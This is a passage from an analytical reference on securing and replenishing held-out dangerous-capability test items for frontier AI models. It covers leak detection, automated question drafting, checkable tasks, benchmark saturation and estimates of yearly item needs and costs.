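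The pilot was still useful despite these weaknesses. To get the prompts, a developer would have had to tamper with its own cloud service or hide code that sent them out, and either is much harder to do by accident than keeping a log.

The term "double-blind" suggests a protection the pilot did not provide. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is receiving the drug, so their expectations can't affect the results. AVERI knew it was testing Gemini, which could have influenced its graders. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) had already used the more accurate term "mutual privacy" for keeping both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets.

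### Canary strings

Evaluators who do send questions to developers need a way to tell whether the questions have leaked. SecureBio puts canary strings in its tests and checks for tasks that may have become public. A canary string is a long random code that appears only in the test's files. The owner can search the web for it, and a developer can use it to find and delete copies of the test before training a model.

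An evaluator can also give a model the first half of the code and ask it to continue. If the missing half has 16 characters, each a digit or a letter from A to F, a random guess has less than one chance in ten billion billion of being right, so a model that completes the code has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. But that text may not have included any questions, because people sometimes quote the code when they discuss a test.

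A model's failure to complete the code is weak evidence that the test is safe. The model may have trained on the file without memorising the code, and reworded or translated copies of a question usually leave the code out. The code also doesn't reach the developer's logs if the evaluator sends only the text of each question. Adding it to every question would mark the logs, but it might also reveal to the model that it is taking a test.

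### Comparing shared and reserve items

SecureBio regularly compares models' scores on its shared items with their scores on its secret reserve sets, which can reveal leaks that canary strings miss. If only the shared items have leaked, a model that trained on them should score higher on the shared set.

Chance also produces differences. If a model answers a share p of both sets correctly, with n₁ shared items and n₂ reserve items, the standard error of the difference is

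√[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

With 200 shared items, 100 reserve items and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 6.1 percentage points, so a difference is significant at the 95% level if it exceeds about 12 points (1.96 standard errors).

A leaked item raises the score only if the model would otherwise have missed it. If the model would score 50% without a leak, a 12-point gap therefore means that about 24% of the shared items have leaked, or 48 of the 200, assuming it recalls every leaked answer. If it recalls only some of them, more items must have leaked to produce that gap.

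The comparison would catch a leak of that size only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. An 80% chance of detection requires a true gap of about 17 points, which means that a third of the shared items have leaked.

The next table gives the smallest significant gap for three sizes of test, again assuming scores near 50%. The smallest test has 96 items, like World Class Biology. SecureBio's published rules do not give the real sizes of its reserve sets.

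| Shared items | Reserve items | Smallest significant gap | Share of shared items leaked | Cost of the reserve at $2,150 an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 21 points | 42% | about $69,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 12 points | 24% | $215,000 |
| 1,152 | 576 | 5 points | 10% | about $1.2 million |

Running the same items again hardly helps. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 on the virology test at least ten times and reported a margin of only 0.3 points on its score, which means the model mostly got the same items right every time. That margin doesn't account for the chance that one set contains more items the model can answer. With ten runs and similarly consistent answers, the smallest significant gap in the 200-and-100 example would fall only from 12 points to about 11.

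Retesting older models helps more. If their results explain half the variation in which items a new model gets right, the evaluator can adjust for them and lower the smallest significant gap to about 8.5 points. A gap of that size corresponds to a leak of about 17% of the shared items.

Leaks are harder to detect in stronger models, which can already answer most of the leaked items. With 200 shared and 100 reserve items, the comparison can detect a leak of about an eighth of the shared items in a model that would otherwise score 20%. In a model that would otherwise score 90%, it would miss a leak of half the shared items more often than not. An evaluator could look for leaks in the developer's weaker models, which may have trained on the same data. But Trask and colleagues cite research by Schaeffer and others that found leaked items inflate larger models' scores more, so a small model may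 not have memorised them.

A significant gap doesn't prove that items have leaked. If an evaluator compares ten models on four tests, about one of the 40 comparisons will show a suspicious gap by chance. The owner also has to choose the reserve items at random. The WMDP team, for example, kept its most hazardous questions private, and a model might do worse on those because they are harder or because it refuses more of them. The comparison also can't detect contamination that affects the shared and reserve sets equally, such as training on a paper that the writers used for both.

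Neither SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report nor its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment gives the results of a reserve-set comparison. Publishing the gap and its margin of error would not reveal any questions. It would also follow the advice in a Canadian government post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, that evaluators give people enough information to understand and trust their results.

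An evaluator who tests a proprietary model on reserve items through the developer's service sends those items to the developer. If the developer stores both sets and later trains on them, the model's scores rise on both and the gap between the scores disappears. The evaluator can delay this by sending each developer only a small, fresh part of the reserve each time, but smaller samples make leaks harder to detect. Running the reserve items in an enclave avoids that trade-off if the enclave's protections hold. In the pilot, AVERI used prompts from the AILuminate benchmark's reserve set.

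## Can templates or AI models write the new questions?

Good security slows the loss of questions, but someone still has to replace the ones that leak or become too easy. In the earlier worked example, each finished item takes 21.5 hours, and experts spend 16 of those writing drafts, so drafting is the obvious task to automate. Exam organisations have generated questions from templates for more than a decade and have more recently tried language models.

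### One template, many questions

Gierl and Lai (2025), in *Automated Item Generation*, describe three steps in automatic item generation. Specialists write a question with variable parts, called an item model. They then identify and organise the content that can fill those parts, and software combines that content into new questions.

*Using a Hybrid of AI and Template-Based Method in Automatic Item Generation* (Kıyak and Kononowicz, 2025) gives a harmless example. A 22-year-old woman sees her doctor about a cough and body aches, and the examinee must choose the most likely diagnosis from five. Four details in the question can vary.

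| Detail | Suggests a common cold | Suggests influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Cough | mild | persistent and dry, or severe and hacking |
| Body aches | slight | moderate, or severe |
| Onset | over a few days, or gradually over more than a week | suddenly, over a few hours |
| Temperature | 37°C | 37.5 to 38°C, or over 38°C |

These details combine in 81 ways, but most mix signs of both illnesses and have no clear answer. If the software keeps only those in which all four details point to the same illness, ten remain, two for colds and eight for influenza. Adding ten possible ages and two sexes would turn those ten questions into 200 without testing anything new.

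Published yields can therefore mislead. *Feasibility assurance* (Falcão, Costa and Pêgo, 2022), a review of the method in medicine, cites one team that produced 1,248 items from a single template in six hours, and specialists who wrote 25 items by hand and then generated 9,496.

The Medical Council of Canada uses templates for its licensing exam. *Can automated item generation be used to develop high quality MCQs* (2020) reports that a committee of eight to ten experts usually needed 10 to 20 minutes to approve one hand-written item. For generated items, the committee reviewed the template instead. It then took 90 to 120 minutes to generate 80 to 100 items and have one expert approve them.

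Four physicians rated the quality of 51 items of each kind without knowing which were which, and their ratings showed no significant difference. However, they agreed on an item's overall quality only 27% of the time, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also took just one item from each template, so their result is evidence that a template can produce a good question, but not that a hundred of its variants would make a good test.

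Whether a template saves time or money depends on how many of its variants the organisation can use. Falcão, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *A suggestive approach for assessing item quality, usability and validity*, timed 20 volunteers at a Portuguese medical school. On average, they took 74 minutes to build a template and 31.5 minutes to write one question by hand, so a template saves drafting time once it yields three usable questions. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Automatic Item Generation* includes the cost of the technology and puts the break-even point much higher, at 173 to 247 questions within one narrow area of school mathematics.

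An evaluator who needs 100 items spread over dozens of topics would never want that many in one area. Specialist biology questions cost far more to write by hand than school mathematics questions, which should lower the break-even point. But biology templates would also cost more to build.

### What variants have in common

Variants of one question can differ in difficulty even when the changes look trivial. Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Item Generation*, gave four versions of a 50-question test to 2,218 students at 12 British medical schools. For 21 of the 46 templates they analysed, success rates on the easiest and hardest variants differed by at least 15 percentage points. In one question about lung disease, fewer students answered correctly when the variant said the patient had lost two kilograms, apparently because the weight loss made them suspect cancer.

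Each school took only one version, so differences between schools may explain part of the gap. *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty* (Chen, Zilles and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 300 templates from university science and engineering courses and found that the choice of values usually had no significant effect on difficulty. Changing a number in a physics question probably affects difficulty less than changing a symptom in a medical one, and laboratory troubleshooting questions are more like the medical ones.

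A template can also copy a fault into many items. One template used by Westacott and colleagues produced variants with more than one correct answer. The researchers found the problem only by reading the variants, as it did not show in the students' scores.

Leaks can also do more damage to a test built from templates. Suppose a test has ten items from each of ten templates, and one item from each of five templates leaks. A model trained on the leaked items may learn the patterns behind 50 questions instead of the answers to five, which is called distributional contamination. Templates also make the test less informative. If answers to items from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 items provide only as much information as about 18 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for related models.

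Templates may be more useful for detecting memorisation. A model that has memorised "common cold" as the answer to one variant might repeat it for a patient with a sudden high fever. If a model scores well on questions that may have leaked but badly on fresh variants, the evaluator has reason to suspect a leak, provided that older models find both sets equally hard.

### Questions drafted by language models

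A language model can draft the template itself. Kıyak and Kononowicz had GPT-4 propose the details and rules for the cold-or-influenza question while an expert approved each step. The process took less than ten minutes. They did not test the resulting questions on students.

A Swiss specialist exam in gynaecology and obstetrics provides better evidence, because real candidates answered questions drafted by a model. *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* (Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from GPT-4o with drafts that eight specialists wrote for a workshop. A review board judged the drafts without knowing which came from the model.

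| | GPT-4o drafts | Specialists' drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 90 | 25 |
| Sent to the review board | 45 | 23 |
| Approved | 23 | 15 |
| Survival rate | 26% | 60% |
| Average share of correct answers in the exam | 84.7% | 73.5% |

The model's questions separated strong candidates from weak ones about as well as the specialists' did, but they were easier. On six of the model's 11 single-answer questions, no wrong option drew as many as 5% of the specialist-level candidates. The model also kept repeating familiar topics and could not produce usable questions on some others. The exam included only 12 of its questions, and GPT-4o is an old model, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

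Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues used newer models in a system called FLAME. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, generated tests of machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance from five textbooks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, in these steps:

1. The writing model summarises a chapter and maps how its ideas depend on one another.
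2. It builds a chain of reasoning that leads to an answer, then writes a multiple-choice question that requires that chain.
3. It adds any missing information and removes references to the textbook.
4. The checking model confirms that each step of the reasoning holds, that the key follows from it and that the other options are wrong.
5. Drafts that fail the final check go back for repair up to three times, and software removes near-duplicates.

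The second step makes checking easier because the checking model only has to follow an argument. FLAME turned 2,080 drafts into 1,854 items for $515 in model fees, or about 28 cents an item.

A PhD graduate in machine learning and a PhD student in finance then each solved a random sample of questions from their field. They found wrong answer keys for three of 100 machine-learning questions and none of 102 finance questions. The share of wrong keys across the three tests is therefore probably below 5%, far lower than the audits described earlier found in hand-written sets.

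The experts also examined 88 items on which Gemini's or Claude's answer disagreed with the key, and found only two wrong keys. This check could have missed other wrong keys, because the same two models had written and approved the items, and a mistake they shared would not have shown up as a disagreement.

Islam and colleagues tested for contamination by hiding one wrong option from each question and asking three leading models to guess it. The models succeeded much less often than on three older public tests, which suggests that they had not memorised the FLAME items. But the items were new, and the textbooks they were based on may well have been in the models' training data. The test cannot show whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or recalled it from a textbook.

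### Obstacles for dangerous-capability tests

Nobody appears to have published a biosecurity question set produced by a system like FLAME. SecureBio bans language models from drafting questions, and a textbook can't supply the unpublished knowledge SecureBio looks for. A model could work from specialists' unpublished laboratory notes, but someone would have to collect those notes and judge whether a model should see them.

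A model may also write questions that suit its own strengths. Gemini chose the problems and wrote the answers for FLAME, and it answered every question correctly in 27 of the 40 machine-learning topics, compared with six for Claude Opus 4.6 and four for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Gemini may know the subject better. But if a question writer's habits favour its own answers, rival models will look weaker than they are. Evaluators can reduce this bias by drafting questions with several unrelated models.

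A greater difficulty is that a safety test needs questions the strongest models can't yet answer. Starting from the answer sometimes produces such a question. For instance, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. This method doesn't work for practical laboratory knowledge, because a model that doesn't know why a procedure fails can't write the correct answer.

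A model may also refuse to help. SecureBio's ABC-Bench includes a task about the safety screening of DNA orders, with a prompt that disguises the purpose. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused the task on every attempt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and the downloadable models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 mostly complied. The task asked models to solve a problem rather than write one, but some models would probably also refuse to draft hazardous questions.

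A downloadable model might comply and would keep the drafts away from developers, but such models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, so their questions may be too easy. Even a successful system would create a new hazard, because it could produce thousands of checked answers to dangerous questions.

### How much expert time drafting would save

Expert review quickly becomes the main cost. FLAME's experts spent an average of 24 minutes on each item. Reviewing all 1,854 items at that pace would take about 740 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $74,000, compared with $515 for drafting.

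In the earlier example, review took two hours a draft and baseline testing added 1.5 hours for each finished item. If a model does all the writing, the expert hours per finished item are

2/s + 1.5,

where s is the survival rate.

| Survival rate of AI drafts | Expert hours per finished item | Change from 21.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as for human drafts in the example | 5.5 | 74% less |
| 26%, as in the Swiss exam | 9.3 | 57% less |
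| 10% | 21.5 | none |
| 5% | 41.5 | 93% more |

Automated drafting therefore saves expert time only if more than one draft in ten survives. The Swiss reviewers never required a question to be too hard for a leading AI model, so the survival rate for a safety test could be much lower. Discarding easy drafts automatically would save review time, but the remaining drafts would be more likely to have wrong answer keys. Two hours may also be too little to verify an answer that no published source contains.

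The saving might be larger if the expert supplied the central idea and the model did the rest, such as wording the question, proposing wrong options and looking for missing conditions. Experts can check that kind of work quickly.

### Tasks that need no secret answer

Some tasks have no answer key to steal, because a program or an experiment can judge the model's output. ABC-Bench has three such tasks. In one, an AI agent writes code for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid to join pieces of DNA. A program checks whether the code runs in a simulator, uses the right volumes and heats the mixture correctly. Another task asks for DNA fragments that will join into a given sequence, and a program checks whether the fragments would do so.

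Any solution that meets the criteria counts, and the evaluator can vary the target sequence, so memorising one solution helps little. But a developer could train a model on the type of task or on the grading rules. Some prompts are also too hazardous to publish. Liu and colleagues did not publish the prompt for the DNA-screening task.

They also checked the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the code, and an assistant passed error messages back to it until the code ran. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the correct DNA. Three successes at a standard procedure are a small sample, but they link a computer score to a physical result, which an answer key can't do.

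Checkable tasks still become too easy for models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on the robot task in all ten runs, so it can no longer measure a difference between them. Biologists with programming experience, who received $200 a task, averaged between 20% and 33% on the three tasks. Liu and colleagues caution that their format may understate the biologists' ability, since a biologist would normally design fragments with dedicated software instead of writing code.

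The first version of Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems had no answer key to leak, because it consisted of 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. One problem is to find a polynomial with a rare kind of symmetry. Nobody knew how to find one when Epoch AI released the set, but a computer can quickly check any proposed polynomial.

Epoch AI removes a problem from the set once someone publishes a solution, because later models can look it up. It charges for access to the checking programs to help pay for new problems. It also acknowledges that a program may accept a solution that meets the stated conditions without the mathematical advance the problem's author intended.

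This design suits a search for new abilities better than it suits a test meant to rule them out. Epoch AI wanted problems with at least an 80% chance of being solvable as stated, but contributors often put the chance between 50% and 80%. If the average were 75%, three or four of the 14 problems would have no solution that the program could accept. Solving a problem is impressive, but a model may fail only because the problem has no such solution.

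Dangerous abilities that need only a computer are the easiest to check this way. They include designing DNA, programming laboratory robots, and breaking into a test network, where a program can confirm whether the agent reached a protected file.

Practical troubleshooting in biology is much harder to check. Fully testing advice about a failed experiment requires repeating the experiment, which can take weeks. If the experiment involves a dangerous pathogen, repeating it could create the hazard the evaluator wants to prevent. Nobody could responsibly test whether a modified virus spreads more easily or whether a plan for an attack would work. Evaluators can substitute a harmless organism, but then they have to argue that success with it predicts success with the dangerous one.

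A program also can't check whether a model could coach a novice through laboratory work or choose the most promising of several untested approaches. Testing the coaching takes a trial with human participants. For troubleshooting and for choosing between untested approaches, a specialist's written answer is still the most practical standard.

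## How many new items does frontier evaluation need each year?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many new held-out items dangerous-capability testing needs each year. The totals below are this reference's own estimates. They combine the costs and survival rates from earlier sections with a few round assumptions that readers can change. The basic calculation is

new items per year = risk areas × items per form × new forms per area,

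where a form is the particular set of items given in one test.

### How many items one form needs

A form is a sample of the questions that specialists could have written on a subject, so a model's score depends partly on which ones they happened to write. For a model with a true score of p and a form of n independent items, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n].

The table also shows how often a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score below an 85% threshold by chance.

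| Items | Margin at a 50% score | Chance that a true 90% lands below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 10.0 points | 5% |
| 250 | 6.2 points | 0.4% |
| 384 | 5.0 points | under 0.1% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. A margin of three percentage points would take 1,067 items, and a margin of one point would take about 9,600.

SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% ± 0.6% on the 96 items of World Class Biology. Like the virology test's margin discussed earlier, the 0.6 almost certainly covers only the variation between repeat runs. The choice of items alone gives the score a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% margin of about 10. If 0.6 is the standard error of a ten-run average, single-run scores typically varied by about 1.9 points. They would have varied by about 5 if the model had the same chance of answering every item correctly.

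The small margin is right for predicting what GPT-5.5 would score on a repeat of the same 96 questions. Estimating how much rare biology the model knows requires the larger margin, which gives a range of about 43% to 63%.

Comparisons between models fall in between, because an easy set of questions raises both scores. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% ± 1.0% on the World Class Biology items it did not refuse, four points above GPT-5.5. If the two models disagreed on a fifth of the items, the standard error of the gap would be about 4.5 points. Another 96 questions of the same kind could therefore easily reverse the order, even though the published margins make GPT-5.4 look clearly better.

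The estimates below assume 250 items per form. Three of SecureBio's four question sets are smaller than that, and the fourth, the virology test, has 322 items. If two forms each have 250 different items, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of nearly nine percentage points, which is one reason to retest old models whenever the items change.

### How long an item lasts

Leaks and wrong answer keys remove some items, but every item eventually becomes too easy. The broadest study of this is by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), who examined 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They gave each one a saturation index,

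S = e^(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best models' scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the top five models can't be told apart. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, 11.4 points separated first from fifth, and the index is 0.22.

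Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and 14 of those 29 reached 0.9. At an index of 0.7, the top model leads the fifth by only about 0.6 standard errors.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself, which treated Math-500 as if it had about 22 problems. With all 500 counted, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.14. When they tested this choice, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

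The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. LiveBench, a test whose owners regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 although the leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the gaps between scores may widen again as models improve. SecureBio's pathogen test would have a similar index if only open models counted, because the five best score within one point of each other, at around 60%.

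Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. The two shares give very different estimates of how long a benchmark lasts. If the newer benchmarks averaged a year old and saturated at a constant rate, half would be saturated after about 15 months. The same calculation for the older group gives more than four years.

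How the researchers chose benchmarks probably explains part of the discrepancy. They wanted tests in current use, and included those from developers' reports only if they appeared in at least five reports. A benchmark that saturated in 2021 and dropped out of use would not qualify, so the old benchmarks in the study are disproportionately durable ones.

Private test sets resisted saturation no better than public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy to prevent it. But their study included only four private sets. If two were saturated, the true rate for private sets could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The advice is still sensible, because secrecy prevents models from memorising the test but not from learning more biology.

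Larger test sets were less saturated, though this is partly because the saturation index divides by the standard error. Expert-written benchmarks were also less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

The history of individual tests gives a more direct idea of lifetimes.

| Test | Period | Best score | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | late 2023 to late 2025 | 38.8% to 87.7% | 2.0 |
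| Humanity's Last Exam | early 2025 to early 2026 | 13.4% to 44.7% | 2.6 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) | March to September 2026 | 0.37% to 62.7% | about 10 |
| World Class Biology | December 2025 to July 2026 | 63.2% to 68% | 0.7 |

The GPQA scores come from Akhtar and colleagues, and the Humanity's Last Exam scores from the newsletter Understanding AI. The ARC-AGI-3 scores appear in 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese trade article whose title begins "A new flagship every six days on average". The article also reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when run in a purpose-built framework.

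Scores on World Class Biology have changed most slowly, which fits SecureBio's preference for knowledge that models can't find in the literature. The rate of 0.7 points a month is rough, because the December score is for GPT-5.2 Pro, which refused about 16% of the questions and had a margin of 3.8 points even between runs. At that rate, the best model would take more than three years to go from 68% to 95%, compared with a little over a year at GPQA's pace.

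It is therefore reasonable to assume that hard specialist items stay useful for two years on average, or one year on a pessimistic estimate. Easier items stop being useful much sooner. In a discussion published by Epoch AI, the interviewer said that most benchmarks last months and the best last a year or two. OpenAI has also replaced its standard tests for disallowed content because they had become "relatively saturated", and built the new ones around cases that its existing models handled badly.

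A test can stop being useful for ruling out danger long before models saturate it. Models already outscore specialists on all four of SecureBio's sets, so a developer can't use those sets to show that a new model knows less than an expert. Replacement questions would have to be harder than the current ones, and harder questions cost more to write.

Time spent on development also shortens an item's useful life. If a set takes six months to write and stops being hard 18 months after work begins, it is useful for only a year. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, had this problem with MirrorCode, a test in which a model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Models could solve many of the early tasks before the test came out. His colleague Greg Burnham recommends releasing a small trial batch first, so that a team learns quickly whether its questions are too easy.

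### How many models need testing

By 新智元's count, Anthropic released eight flagship models between 1 January and 22 September 2026, and OpenAI released six. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more. Together, the twelve developers averaged about one release every six days. The table also includes identifiable releases from three other American developers, whose totals are minimums. Some of the models are small, cheap versions.

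| Developer | Releases from January to 22 September 2026 | Later releases include |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Cyber |
| Google | at least 3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.8 Flash) | Gemini 4 |
| Meta | at least 2 (Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.3) | Muse Wonder |
| SpaceXAI | at least 2 (Grok 4.5 and 4.7) | none counted |

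These five developers therefore made at least 21 releases in less than nine months, and the pace is rising. 新智元 calculates that Anthropic released a model every 46 days on average in the first half of the year and every 26 days in the second. At the faster rate, Anthropic alone would release 14 models a year. Developers also change models between releases. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out in September.

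Many releases probably don't need a complete set of new tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says the company publishes a system card with every major release, but has to publish a new risk analysis only if a model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, and Anthropic says Claude Opus 5, released in July, is not more capable overall than Fable 5. An evaluator could reasonably check models like these briefly with old items and save the new ones for models that advance the frontier.

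This saving is risky because someone has to judge that a model is no more capable before it has been fully tested. Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first deployed externally, and again if the model shows meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, gave the company only 10% for evaluation frequency. It argued that by the time a developer notices a jump in ability, the jump may be too large for its safeguards.

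Testing several versions of one model requires more runs but few new items. Anthropic usually evaluates multiple snapshots of a model during training, and gives outside evaluators versions with and without training to refuse harmful requests. The same test form can be used for all of them without giving the developer any more questions.

The releases also come in clusters. In one week in early September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google updated their models on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. In July, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 all came out in time for the same issue of a safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). An evaluator could prepare one form for each cluster and use it on every developer's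 model within a few weeks.

The estimates below assume that five developers each have four release rounds a year, which makes 20 full tests. The total number of releases is well over 20, but the number that advance a developer's abilities may be close to it.

### Three ways to supply the items

Assume five risk areas: biology, chemistry, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. An evaluator could then choose among three policies.

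- **Reused bank.** The evaluator keeps 500 items in each area, draws forms of 250 from them, and replaces half of the bank each year.
- **Shared forms.** The evaluator writes a new form in each area for each of the four release rounds and gives it to all five developers' models.
- **Separate forms.** The evaluator writes a new form in each area for each of the 20 releases.

The costs use the earlier worked example, in which half the drafts survive and a finished item costs $2,150 before overhead.

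| | Reused bank | Shared forms | Separate forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 5 × 500 × ½ | 5 × 250 × 4 | 5 × 250 × 20 |
| New items per year | 1,250 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Drafts per year | 2,500 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost per year | $2.7 million | $10.8 million | $53.8 million |
| Cost per release tested | $134,000 | $538,000 | $2.7 million |

Filling the reused bank in the first place would take another 2,500 items, or about $5.4 million.

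The reused bank costs less because developers see the same items repeatedly. If each test draws a random half of the bank through a developer's own service, that developer will have received 94% of the bank after four tests. The evaluator replaces 250 items in each area, which is enough for one completely unseen form a year, so the other three tests have to include items that the developer could have trained on. The policy makes much more sense if models run on the evaluator's computers or in a secure enclave, where items stop being useful mainly because they become too easy. The evaluator can then retire the easy half of the bank and keep the items that still distinguish between strong models.

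With shared forms, every developer's first test in a round uses items it has never received. A second release in the same round gets less protection because the developer has already received the items. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 about three weeks apart in September, so a form used on both would have been new to Anthropic only when Fable 5.1 was tested. Three weeks leaves little time to train a model on logged questions and prepare it for release, but an evaluator could still hold back part of each form for second releases.

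Separate forms cost five times as much as shared ones and add little protection, because they only guard against a leak from one developer to another within a single round, which is probably rare. They also make models harder to compare, because each model answers different questions. An evaluator could instead spend the $2.7 million per release on a human trial, which would provide more convincing evidence.

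Shared forms are therefore the best of the three options for tests that run on developers' servers, and this reference's central estimate is 5,000 new items a year.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the shared-forms policy | New items per year | Cost at $2,150 an item |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5,000 | $10.8 million |
| 96 items per form | 1,920 | $4.1 million |
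| 384 items per form | 7,680 | $16.5 million |
| Two rounds a year | 2,500 | $5.4 million |
| Eight rounds a year | 10,000 | $21.5 million |
| Biology and chemistry only | 2,000 | $4.3 million |
| 10% of items prove faulty after entering the bank | 5,556 | $11.9 million |
| A new reserve set half the size of each form | 7,500 | $16.1 million |

The number of risk areas may be the easiest to reduce. A program can check whether an AI agent broke into a test network, so cyber evaluators can rely less on written questions with secret answers. Adaptive testing could also shorten the forms, although choosing items at random often works as well once a form has about 50 items.

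The price per item could change the total more than any row in the table. If hazard reviews raise the price to $2,900, the annual cost would be $14.5 million. If only 20% of drafts are too hard for current models, each finished item costs $5,400 and the total rises to $27 million. Prices are likely to rise. Epoch AI considers the old approach to benchmarks obsolete. That approach used short text questions that were easy to grade and that experts answered better than models. Epoch AI suggests relaxing one of those features, for example by adding images or longer tasks, but warns that the resulting tests take more time and money.

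Combining the assumptions gives a very wide range. An evaluator who covers only biology and chemistry, with 96 items per form and two rounds a year, needs 384 items, which cost about $830,000. An evaluator who covers five areas, with 384 items per form and eight rounds a year, needs 15,360 items, which cost about $83 million at the higher price of $5,400 per item. The second budget is a hundred times the first, so the central estimate is useful mainly for judging the scale of the work.

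Exam organisations already work at a similar scale. The computerised exam described earlier, with 105,000 takers, needed 630 new items a year. For each risk area, a reused bank would need 250 new items a year, shared forms would need 1,000, about 60% more than the exam, and separate forms would need 5,000, about eight times as many as the exam.

The business school admissions test spreads its costs over far more people, at $9 to $15 per taker, compared with $538,000 per release for shared forms. It also has many more potential writers, since any good mathematics teacher can write a question for it, while few people can write a question about a failed virus culture that the best AI models would get wrong.

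### Are there enough specialists?

The work looks manageable when measured in hours. In the worked example, a finished item takes 21.5 hours of expert time. At 1,800 working hours a year, the reused bank requires the equivalent of about 15 full-time specialists, compared with 60 for shared forms and about 300 for separate forms.

Specialists rarely write questions full time. The 68 contributors to the virology test produced fewer than five finished items each. If future writers average five a year, which takes each of them about two weeks, far more people will be needed than if they wrote full time.

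| | Reused bank | Shared forms | Separate forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours per year | 27,000 | 108,000 | 538,000 |
| Full-time equivalents | 15 | 60 | 300 |
| Writers at five finished items each | 250 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Writers per risk area | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |

The reused bank needs fewer writers in each area than the virology test had, so finding them is clearly possible. Shared forms need about as many writers as Humanity's Last Exam attracted, but that exam needed them only once. A secret test would need 1,000 vetted people every year in five sensitive fields.

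The number of qualified people is unclear, but employers' rules and export controls must make the number available much smaller. As an invented example, if half the qualified people in a field are eligible and one in ten of those agrees to write, the field would need 4,000 qualified people to supply the 200 writers that shared forms require. Molecular biology could easily supply that many writers, but a particular family of dangerous viruses may have fewer than 4,000 specialists worldwide.

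The shortage is worst for the rarest knowledge, such as the material in World Class Biology. In the worked example, each item could involve a writer, a reviewer and three specialists who attempt it for the human baseline. If only five people understand a topic, all five would see every question about it. Nobody would be left to give an independent opinion in a dispute, and one careless person could leak all the questions.

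An evaluator could instead hire a few specialists full time. If each finished item takes 16 hours to write, one person could produce about 110 a year. But specialists have a limited amount of unpublished experience to draw on, and they stop gaining more when they leave the laboratory to write questions. Each full-time writer would also know the answers to far more of the question bank than an occasional contributor would.

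More money and staff speed up some of this work. Burnham says mathematicians can write problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems in parallel, although he still has to review each one. Adamczewski guesses that AI tools roughly double how fast he builds benchmarks, though he is very unsure of the figure. If AI models drafted every item and half the drafts survived, shared forms would need about 15 full-time specialists instead of 60, but nobody has shown such a survival rate for questions that the best models can't answer.

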